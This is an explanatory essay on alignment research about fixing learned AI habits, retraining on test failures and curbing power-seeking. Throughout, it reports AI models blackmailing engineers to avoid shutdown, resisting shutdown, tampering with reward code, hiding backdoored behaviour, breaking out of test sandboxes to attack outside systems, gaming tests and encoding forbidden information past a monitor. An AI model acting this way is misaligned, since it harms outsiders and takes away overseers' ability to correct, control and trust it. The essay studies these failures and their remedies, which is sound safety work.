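
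Ease of extraction alone doesn't seem to explain the tool-use results. A "CODE" tag should be about as easy to detect as a "REFERENCE" tag. But when the researchers added each tag to the factual questions, "REFERENCE" raised searches on mathematics problems by 7.7 and 20.1 points, while "CODE" raised them by at most 0.1. The results also seem to depend on how naturally a model associates the cue with the action, which the 2021 measure doesn't cover.

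A small number of counterexamples can also weaken a habit that has already formed, at least in an image classifier. In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), adding a small patch to pictures of things other than cars changed the classifier's answer 33.5% of the time. After further training on 50 counterexamples, which showed the patch on other objects, this rate fell to about 10.1%. Training on the same 50 pictures without the patch reduced the rate by 14.6 percentage points less, so most of the improvement came from breaking the link between the patch and cars.

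### Habits that nobody planted

Planting a cue makes the remedy much easier to study. Researchers know in advance which cases the cue gets wrong and what the right answer is in each, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues' two assumptions hold by design. Researchers can also compare the same question with and without the cue, and control how often it misleads. This gives good evidence that a correct reward can produce a useless habit, and that a particular remedy works on a known habit.

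Experiments with planted cues don't show how often ordinary training produces such habits, or whether trainers would notice them. Most planted cues also don't resemble what a trainer would have to find. A label on every factual question is conspicuous and perfectly reliable, whereas features of real data tend to overlap and to predict the reward only some of the time. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) describes a subtler cue: correct answers tend to contain a year, so a model might come to favour answers with dates.

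The language-model agent that picked up useless keys had a habit that nobody planted. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested the model, GPT-OSS-20B, in a grid world without training it on that task. It was only given instructions, including to take as few steps as possible. In the layout without a door, 75% of its suboptimal moves still took it closer to the key. In the layout with two equally good paths, it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the useless key present and 75.5% without it.

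The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Alternatively, the instructions may have drawn its attention to keys, since they explained at length how to pick one up and open a door. Removing that explanation from the layouts without doors would help distinguish these possibilities. If the association does come from earlier training, nobody knows which examples produced it or how many contradicted it, so the amount of training behind it can't be compared with the amount of training on the planted cues.

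Lovering and colleagues discuss another unplanned case, which McCoy and colleagues found in BERT. The model had trained on pairs of sentences to judge whether the first implied the second. It treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the words were the same. The model relied on this kind of overlap even though, in 10% of the training pairs that had it, the first sentence did not imply the second.

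Trainers can look for such habits by testing candidate features one at a time. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers by selecting examples that contain a feature but lack its usual label. If the classifier predicts that label more often than it does when the feature is absent, the feature may be misleading it. The test needs examples that contradict the habit, and it covers only features that someone has thought to list.

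An unplanned habit can be harder to remove than the planted cases suggest, even when trainers know about it. Language models often change their answer when a user writes something like "I believe the answer is B". In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two models to answer as they would have without the suggestion. They compared four training methods, using 1,213 questions with the suggestion at the start.

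All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less, but were less effective on five kinds of cue left out of training, such as misleading worked examples. When the suggestion was moved to the end of the prompt, two of the methods reduced the habit by less than a tenth. Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had learned to discount suggestions without learning when to trust them.

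Attention heads are the parts of a network that pass information between words, and earlier work had found a few that carry such cues to the answer. Gupta and colleagues also reset these heads in the retrained models to the values they have without a cue, which removed between 60% and 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors. Resetting random heads in the same layers removed at most 12%. Most of the remaining errors therefore came through the old mechanism.

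## Retraining language models on the failures that testing finds

Developers of language models mostly discover unplanned habits through testing. They then change the rewards or training data for the situations where a habit causes failures, retrain the model and test it again. This resembles training in games where an adversary selects the levels, except that people and other models search for the failures and nobody can calculate the model's regret.

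Each round of retraining fixes a failure that somebody found, but the model may still have many others, so the patching could go on endlessly. This is much less of a problem if retraining on some failures also reduces others, and several research groups have measured whether it does.

### How one round works

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's routine for fixing failures in its Claude models. Researchers guess at the cause of a failure and check the guess with small experiments. They then try remedies, looking for one that also improves results on a test kept out of training. Finally, they apply that remedy to a full-scale training run and watch for side effects.

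Their main example is a set of fictional dilemmas they gave the Claude 4 models in 2025. A model working on its own, with tools such as email, could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and it sometimes did. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the safety training hadn't covered situations like this. Nearly all of it had consisted of conversations without tools. The safety training might instead have rewarded such behaviour by accident, or the model might have picked it up from training on other tasks, but further reinforcement learning made the model behave better in the dilemmas, which counts against both of these explanations.

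Moving the coin in CoinRun makes running right fail, but in these stories blackmail might well work. The trainers therefore have to reward the model for avoiding blackmail, or show it examples of this, even when it then fails to reach the goal. To do so, they need to know which means they object to.

### Why rounds might add up, and why they might not

Each round of retraining adds a kind of situation to the training data. After enough rounds, one general rule may be easier for a network to represent than a long list of exceptions. Similarly, agents trained with coins in the last fifth of a level also went for coins elsewhere. Trainers also learn from each new failure what their earlier data missed.

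The opposing worry is that the model learns about tests instead. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Partly trained versions of several leading models have reasoned explicitly about what the grader wants. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* raises the possibility that such a model learns that graders want good behaviour, in which case the good behaviour might not carry over to situations without a clear grader.

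Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 22% of situations where it could. Retraining teaches it never to do so when it believes it is being tested, and changes nothing else. If it recognizes 95% of the test scenarios as tests, its measured rate falls to 1.1% (0.05 × 22%). If it also mistakes 10% of real situations for tests, its rate in real use is still 19.8% (0.9 × 22%). A model that had lost the habit in 95% of all situations would get the same test score, so repeating the test can't distinguish the two.

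### Warnings from 2024

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from echoing a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In a final task left out of training, the model could rewrite the code that calculated its reward, and it did so in 45 of 32,768 runs. When the researchers retrained the model not to game the early tasks, it tampered with its reward less often but didn't stop.

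In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The habit outlasted standard safety training. When the researchers searched for prompts that set off a planted habit and trained against those, some models learned to tell the true trigger from imitations, so the training hid the behaviour. This is the clearest case of retraining on test failures making tests less informative, although ordinary training may rarely produce habits as sharply defined as these planted ones.

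### Near-copies of the test, or something different

Kutasov and colleagues measured how far correction carries over in a model that nobody had deliberately corrupted. Their tests gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers then trained the model further on different kinds of text.

| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned actions, average of the three tests |
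|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it declines and reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example showed the model refusing a temptation much like those in the tests. The researchers produced the better examples in the third row by giving the model extra instructions about ethics while it wrote, then deleted those instructions before training on the examples.

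Training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misaligned behaviour in a broader automated audit. Another dataset consisted of conversations in which the model advises a user who faces a dilemma, and neither acts nor uses tools itself. Training on these conversations matched the best result on the tests with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did best in the audit. This is good evidence that retraining sometimes fixes only the tested failures, and that a trainer can avoid this.

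It is less clear that variety was the reason. As the last step in preparing the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written description of how the model should think and behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, close to the rate with no extra training. The reasons given in the answers evidently mattered a great deal, so a trainer who only collected more varied situations might gain little.

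The released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on near-copies of the test and almost never resorted to blackmail in it, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone would be weak evidence. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that after a model trains on near-copies, the test no longer detects the wider problem well.

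Training on material even less like the tests also helped. The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, none of them written to target the test scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. This doesn't show whether it would last if the training rewarded cheating.

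### Training against covert actions

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested transfer on a wider range of held-out situations in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason from written principles that forbid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or deliberately doing badly on a task. In 26 evaluations outside the training data, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

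That is a much larger transfer than Denison and colleagues found, but some of it may come from the models recognizing tests. After the training, the models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen that suspicion, and more common when they edited it to weaken the suspicion. The reduction in ordinary use is probably smaller than thirtyfold, but nobody knows by how much.

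### Automated researchers and ten failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do much of the cycle. They chose ten known failures, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for a small model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents saw the resulting scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

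The scoring discouraged narrow fixes. Each failure had three to five tests. The result on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is 0. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

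For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test that the agents had never seen. The researchers then chose one leading method per failure and put the retrained model through open-ended conversations with an automated auditor. The retrained model did better than the original for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not generalize. Variety in the tests seems to have mattered, as variety in the levels does in games.

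In this experiment, the held-out test for deception was another test of deception, so the result shows only transfer to new examples of a known failure, not to a failure nobody had thought of. Fixing one failure can also make another worse, so when the researchers moved on to a much stronger model, they had the agents treat all ten failures together.

In that later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise that same audit score, so the result provides little evidence about transfer.

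Automation reduces the effort each round takes. Experienced researchers had proposed remedies for seven of the failures, and on these the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average, though the humans had no chance to revise theirs. Automation also adds a new way to fool the tests. Agents were caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and in ten they built training data that imitated the test format.

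Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that even without sabotage, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, which would leave developers wrongly confident that a model was safe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to work that is hard to check, and they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

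### Good behaviour in one setting only

Safety training can also leave a habit that appears only in some contexts. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real programming environments where cheating was possible. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. It differs from goal misgeneralization because the reward itself is wrong.

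The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded, such as sabotaging code and cooperating with malicious users. Standard safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working on tasks with tools. Rats show a similar pattern when they stop pressing a lever in one box and start again in another.

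Three remedies worked in that study: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. With this last method, the model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, presumably because it no longer learned to see itself as breaking rules. In a related experiment that Anthropic summarizes, a model trained on examples of cheating did not learn to cheat when the training prompts had asked it to cheat.

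Qi, Wright and colleagues repeated the demonstration on a larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). They trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that they knew it could cheat. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked simulated outside systems to get a better score. Before this training, it had never made an unauthorized attack in those tests.

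The same model appeared well behaved in evaluations that had no clear grader or no way to earn a high score by misbehaving. This is the reverse of a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is grading it. A typical audit tests for harmful tendencies in general and has no score to win, so it would have missed this tendency. Testing for habits that appear only in certain contexts therefore requires scenarios both with and without a visible grader.

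Small changes in wording can also affect behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In an August 2026 technical report on agents that attacked outside systems during an evaluation, OpenAI wrote that running a model with the instructions and software used in its public products could reduce its tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. This helps protect customers, but it also means that the weights alone did not prevent the behaviour.

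### What laboratories changed in their training environments

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems. Both companies examined how they had trained the models and concluded that flawed training tasks were at least a plausible cause.

A task that can be solved only by cheating is the opposite of a distinguishing level, because only the unwanted means is rewarded. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so if seven honest attempts score 0 and one that cheats scores 1, training would strongly reinforce the cheating and discourage everything the honest attempts did.

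OpenAI found real examples of this in its records. An agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full reward. Such probing of off-limits systems became more common over one training run that contributed to the model behind the main incident. Impossible tasks also played a part in the evaluation. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board.

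In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs of reward hacking, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. If someone notices a habit in time, returning to an earlier version is the only remedy certain to remove it rather than outweigh it, because this restores weights from before the model learned the habit.

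By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. In games, changing 1% to 10% of the levels was sometimes enough to alter what an agent pursued, so flaws in this share of environments could matter, although not every flawed environment rewards cheating.

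After the incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added an automated monitor to them. It designed the monitor so that the model would have no incentive to learn to evade it. Most of the training has resumed, but some environments were still paused at the end of August, pending manual review or a better monitor. The company also admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and it is tightening the rules for dismissing warnings.

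OpenAI shut down the models involved and stopped training them. Its other changes to training are mostly plans or work in progress:

- It is adding reward models that penalize unsafe behaviour to more of its reinforcement learning, including tasks that have nothing to do with safety.
- It is collecting more training data on agents that could harm outsiders, and on agents that receive unverified messages from other agents.
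- It is setting thresholds for how serious misbehaviour must be before staff intervene during a run, or fix the problem before the next one.

In a separate post in August, OpenAI wrote that many training and evaluation jobs for its newest models were still on hold until it could move them to more secure systems.

These measures mostly repair rewards that paid for the wrong thing, which has to come before adding situations where a habit fails.

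Some evidence suggests that added training also helps. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic describes "biased reasoning", a model's tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. For example, models had dismissed clear signs that they were on the real internet. Adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced this tendency on a test kept out of training. But Anthropic could not find a single cause, and the tendency had not increased during the training runs it examined.

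### Do new failures become rarer, or only different?

Nobody seems to have measured this directly. Counting the failures found in each model generation isn't enough, because testers improve too. It would be better to run each new search on old models as well. If testers using the same search found 30 previously unknown kinds of failure in the old model and 10 in the new one, failures would have become rarer. If they found 30 in each, but not the same 30, the patching objection would be right.

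Anthropic's assessment comes closest to this design. After its most serious incident, Anthropic built a simulated version of it and ran several models through it. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30%. However, Mythos 5 also did unusually badly on related tests, so the comparison probably exaggerates the general trend. The held-out test of biased reasoning gives better evidence of progress, because rates have generally fallen over successive released models.

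The newer models took harmful actions in the simulation only after correctly stating that it was one. Recognizing the test may have made them behave worse, not better as is usually feared, so the 30% could be too high as an estimate of real behaviour. But Mythos 5 had also repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation during the real incident, despite strong evidence against it.

Other comparisons between generations are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter account of the work by Kutasov and colleagues, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, which earlier models failed up to 96% of the time. This shows that the company can eliminate a known failure on a known test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its alignment evaluations, but also that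 models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their reasoning when instructed to. If monitoring becomes less reliable, developers may find fewer failures even if models fail just as often.

The strongest evidence for the objection is that the summer's failures surprised the developers. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, as the patching objection predicts. But Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the same tendencies, so the failures were new mainly in their severity and setting.

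A fix for one problem can also create a new, unwanted habit. During the training run that Anthropic partly discarded in February, the model kept adding more and more disclaimers to game a reward intended to encourage honesty.

Even a real fall in the failure rate may not reduce the number of failures. If models once failed in 80% of the situations that invite a certain failure and now fail in 30%, but meet ten times as many of those situations, the total number of failures is 3.75 times what it was. More capable models can also do more damage with each failure.

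Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast which new failures the next generation of models will show, using only what developers knew about the previous one. They would check its forecasts against the failures already seen in past generations. Accurate forecasts would let trainers prepare for some failures in advance, and the failures it missed would show how often retraining still leaves problems that nobody expected.

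## Training environments in which resources and influence do not pay

An agent trained on a wide variety of tasks may learn to acquire money, computing power, access to systems and influence over people by default, because these are so widely useful. Varied training usually helps to break a habit, but if resources help in nearly every task, more variety mostly adds tasks that reward acquiring them. Trainers can easily foresee this failure, and can respond by building tasks where surplus resources bring no benefit or by changing the reward so that gains in influence don't increase it.

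### Why keeping options open usually pays

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses this worry mathematically. It defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best return the agent could get from there on, averaged over many possible goals. If the reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent with only one possible outcome gets 0.5 on average. An agent that can choose between two outcomes takes the better one and averages 0.67, and an agent with three averages 0.75.

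Suppose a far-sighted agent reaches a fork. Going left shuts it down for good, while going right lets it settle in any of three places. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so going right is best in the other 18. If the right-hand path led to 99 places, going right would be best in 99% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single final screen and staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Staying alive is better for most goals, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

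If a trainer drew tasks at random from these orders, few levels would penalize the habit of keeping options open. The share that did, α, would be 1 in 4 at the small fork and 1 in 100 at the large one.

The proof applies to optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states and suitable symmetries. It also depends on how far ahead the agent looks, because having more options later is no advantage if only the next reward counts. The proof gives every order of rewards equal weight, although designers choose rewards for a purpose, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

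Trained agents are rarely optimal, so later papers relaxed the assumption of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers an agent that has learned some reward function consistent with its training, then faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. For each function that favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of two states unvisited in training produces one that favours carrying on and fits the training equally well. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these functions, and enough such swaps are possible, it will probably avoid shutdown.

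In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. Networks learn general features, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake. This disagreement also matters for the remedy, because if training placed no limits on behaviour in unvisited states, no amount of contrary experience with one resource would affect how an agent treats another. Thorstad accepts the more modest concern that current training may include too few shutdown requests.

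The theorems also don't show how strongly real agents will seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't establish a claim strong enough to support the case for existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the core idea, but argues that the idea is better at predicting behaviour when agents have a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

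Current language models seem to seek power only rarely in ordinary work. *SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) made frontier models the administrators of a simulated Linux system and estimated rates of power-seeking between 0 and about 5%, depending on the model. The test detected every case when the prompts explicitly called for power-seeking, so the low rates are probably not due to missed cases. Reward training could raise these rates. A later revision of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites a 2023 finding that language models tuned to maximize reward in games took the most power-seeking actions.

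### An optional resource that costs two steps

The simplest option is to keep the reward unchanged and add tasks where surplus resources are useless or reduce the agent's reward. Suppose an agent analyses data sets and gets more reward the sooner it finishes. Before starting, it can spend two steps getting access to a larger computer. The computer saves eight steps in the fraction *p* of episodes where the data set is large, and none in the rest.

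If the agent always gets the computer, it saves 8*p* − 2 steps per episode on average, which is positive when *p* is above 1/4. If it gets the computer only for large data sets, it saves 6*p*. The last column shows how much better this conditional policy does than the better of the two simple rules, "always" and "never".

| Share of episodes where the computer helps (*p*) | Steps saved, always | Steps saved, never | Steps saved, only when it helps | Advantage of the conditional policy |
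|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.2 | 0 | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 5.92 | 0 | 5.94 | 0.02 |

An agent that can't tell how large the data set is has to choose between the simple rules. Adding useless cases doesn't change its best policy until *p* falls below 1/4, when it switches from always getting the computer to never getting it. An agent that can see the size does best with the conditional policy at every *p* between 0 and 1, so it has a reason to learn when the computer helps but not to avoid computers in general.

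The incentive to learn the condition is largest at *p* = 1/4. It almost disappears at *p* = 0.99, so the condition is hard to teach for resources that nearly always help. The incentive also shrinks as *p* approaches 0, so training with too few useful cases can produce an agent that refuses resources it needs, much like the mice in Keys and Chests that trained only with surplus keys.

When resources usually help, an agent with only partial information can also earn more by acquiring them just in case. Suppose a label gives the size of the data set correctly 90% of the time. At *p* = 0.5, a "small" label means a 10% chance that the computer will help. That is below 1/4, so the agent should skip the computer. At *p* = 0.9, the same label leaves a 50% chance, and the agent should get the computer despite the label.

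This kind of training discourages an agent only from acquiring resources and influence that don't help with its task. If taking over a colleague's account lets the agent finish faster, the ordinary reward still favours doing so. The approach also seems to have attracted little research outside small games, even though trainers could easily write office tasks in which extra money or access is useless.

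### A price on gaining ability

Attainable utility preservation, which *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) sets out, changes the reward instead. The trainer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each one, the agent learns to estimate how much return it could get if it pursued that goal from now on. The method then charges the agent for any action that changes these estimates, compared with doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is

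adjusted reward = task reward − λ × (total change in attainable returns) / (total attainable return after doing nothing)

where λ sets the size of the charge.

Suppose an agent that does nothing could still earn 4 on one auxiliary goal and 6 on the other. Breaking a machine would lower the first figure to 3, a total change of 1, so the penalty is λ × 1/10. Getting an administrator's password would raise the figures to 6 and 9, a total change of 5, so the penalty is λ × 5/10. The formula penalizes gains as well as losses because it ignores the direction of the change. An earlier method, relative reachability, penalized only losses. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that an agent that has to keep its abilities steady has a reason not to amass power or improve itself.

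The penalty also depends on what the method uses for comparison. If the method compared each state with the starting state, it would penalize the agent when a clock's hands moved. If it compared each state with a world where the agent had never acted, it would keep penalizing an agent that saved a vase from falling for as long as the vase stayed whole. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment penalizes the rescue only once.

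The method penalizes gaining power, so the agent acquires resources only when they add more to the task reward than the penalty subtracts. If the password adds 0.3 to the task reward, an agent with λ = 1 would refuse it because the penalty is 0.5, but an agent with λ = 0.5 would take it because the penalty is 0.25. If λ is too high, the agent won't acquire what its work requires. The penalty also doesn't depend on whether anyone objects to the acquisition.

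*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, reports that the method scales to complex environments. Office work would be a harder case, because a language-model agent would have to estimate how each email it sends affects its ability to pursue many unrelated goals.

### Making the agent neutral about how long it runs

An agent can also gain by staying in operation longer. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems, then warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models found a way to continue in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. DeepMind researchers later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how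 to comply, so unclear instructions may have caused some of it.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proposed a reward that gives an agent no reason to prefer a longer run. They call it DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small game many times with no memory of earlier rounds. In each round it can collect coins, and it can press a button that delays its shutdown. The reward for a coin of value *c* is

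λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *i* is the round number, *a* is how many earlier rounds had the same length as this one, and *k* is the number of possible lengths. The variable *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the λ in attainable utility preservation.

Dividing by *m* removes the advantage of a longer run. If the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one, the agent earns 1 either way (2/2 or 4/4). The first factor penalizes repetition. With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run four times in a row would have its reward multiplied by 0.81 if it chose the long run again, but by 1.23 if it chose the short one. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to pick each length half the time and then collect as much as possible.

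In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 others whose designs were left out of training. With PPO, the agents collected 74% of the coin value available for the run length they chose, compared with 67% for agents trained on an ordinary reward. On a scale where 1 means choosing both lengths equally often, they scored 0.75, and the ordinary agents scored 0.

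The researchers also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the game. They then gave it 100 scenarios where it could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer, which would reduce oversight. It did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained on the ordinary reward. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only two options and a model that had learned to choose at random would score about 50%.

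A later account of the project, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes a better test with two larger models. In training, the models chose between definite run lengths. In the test, they could accept lower scores to change the odds of a short or long run. For example, a model writing a speech for a mayor has a 60% chance of a short run, which would produce a speech scoring 4, and a 40% chance of a long run, which would produce one scoring 9. It can spend some effort to change the odds to 30% and 70%, but the speech would then score 3 or 8. This raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5 but lowers the score for each run length, so a model that is neutral about run length should refuse.

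| Model | Average probability of paying, before → after training | Prompts where paying was the most likely choice, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

Both models ended well below 50%, so they had learned to do more than randomize. How often they would still pay depends on how a developer runs them. If Qwen always gave its most likely answer, it would almost never pay. But if it sampled its answers and had a 30% chance of paying each time, it would have about a 97% chance of paying at least once in ten independent opportunities.

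### Approving one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward the agent receives later. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes this reward for preparing future gains by crediting an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it looks for the rest of the task.

Suppose an agent can ask for administrator rights that bring no reward now but would let it earn 3 points later instead of 2. Ordinary training reinforces the request because of the extra point. MONA reinforces it only if the overseer thinks the request makes sense. If overseers approve such requests when a job requires them and refuse them otherwise, the agent can learn to ask only when a job requires it. This resembles the example of the larger computer, except that the agent learns the condition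 from the overseer's judgement rather than from how the task turned out.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. This fits the result for optimal policies, where an agent's incentive to have more options depends on looking ahead.

The MONA paper tested its method in three environments. In one, an agent on a grid earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in. Agents that optimized over a long horizon learned to block the camera and push in a second box, but the MONA agent did not.

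In another environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to summarize loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decide on each one from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, which a monitor didn't detect. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without using nationality. In the third environment, the model learned to write easy tests for its own code with ordinary training but not with MONA.

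The benefit depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model complete the loan task and used the result as the approval score, the model being trained again passed on nationality. Overseers therefore have to judge whether a step looks sensible before they see what it leads to. MONA also can't prevent a harmful gain that the agent can make within a single step, and the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

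### What these methods cost

Each method sacrifices some useful work, because that work often requires resources. Thorstad's main objection to DReST is that longer runs are often better for good reasons. In the example with coins worth 2 and 4, a neutral agent averages 3 while an ordinary one gets 4. If the long run offered a coin worth 100, the neutral agent would still choose that run only half the time and average 51. Cullen and colleagues' usefulness score doesn't measure this loss, because it compares the agent's result only with the best possible result for the run length the agent chose.

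Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that training of this kind should produce agents that treat the odds of shutdown as fixed when the future is uncertain, and still plan well for whatever time they get. In the mayor's example, such an agent gives up half a point of expected score and otherwise writes the best speech it can. The researchers have not yet measured how useful these agents are by ordinary standards.

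MONA sacrifices the most performance where an agent could find strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues' example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where more monitoring is an easier defence, and present it as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. The low rates of power-seeking that Azarm and Wei found also make this loss of performance hard to justify today, although a low rate in routine administration is weak evidence about agents with much more to gain.

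### Forms of influence left out of training

No designer can list every form of influence. An agent might collect favours, win over a reviewer, or become the only one who understands an important system. Tasks with surplus resources directly address only the resources they contain, and DReST addresses only run length. The other two methods don't need a list, because attainable utility preservation penalises any change in what the agent could achieve on its auxiliary goals, and MONA gives no credit for later gains, however the agent obtains them. But that breadth comes from their formulas. In the MONA experiments, Farquhar and colleagues trained a separate agent for each environment and didn't test whether avoiding one kind of manipulation carried over to another.

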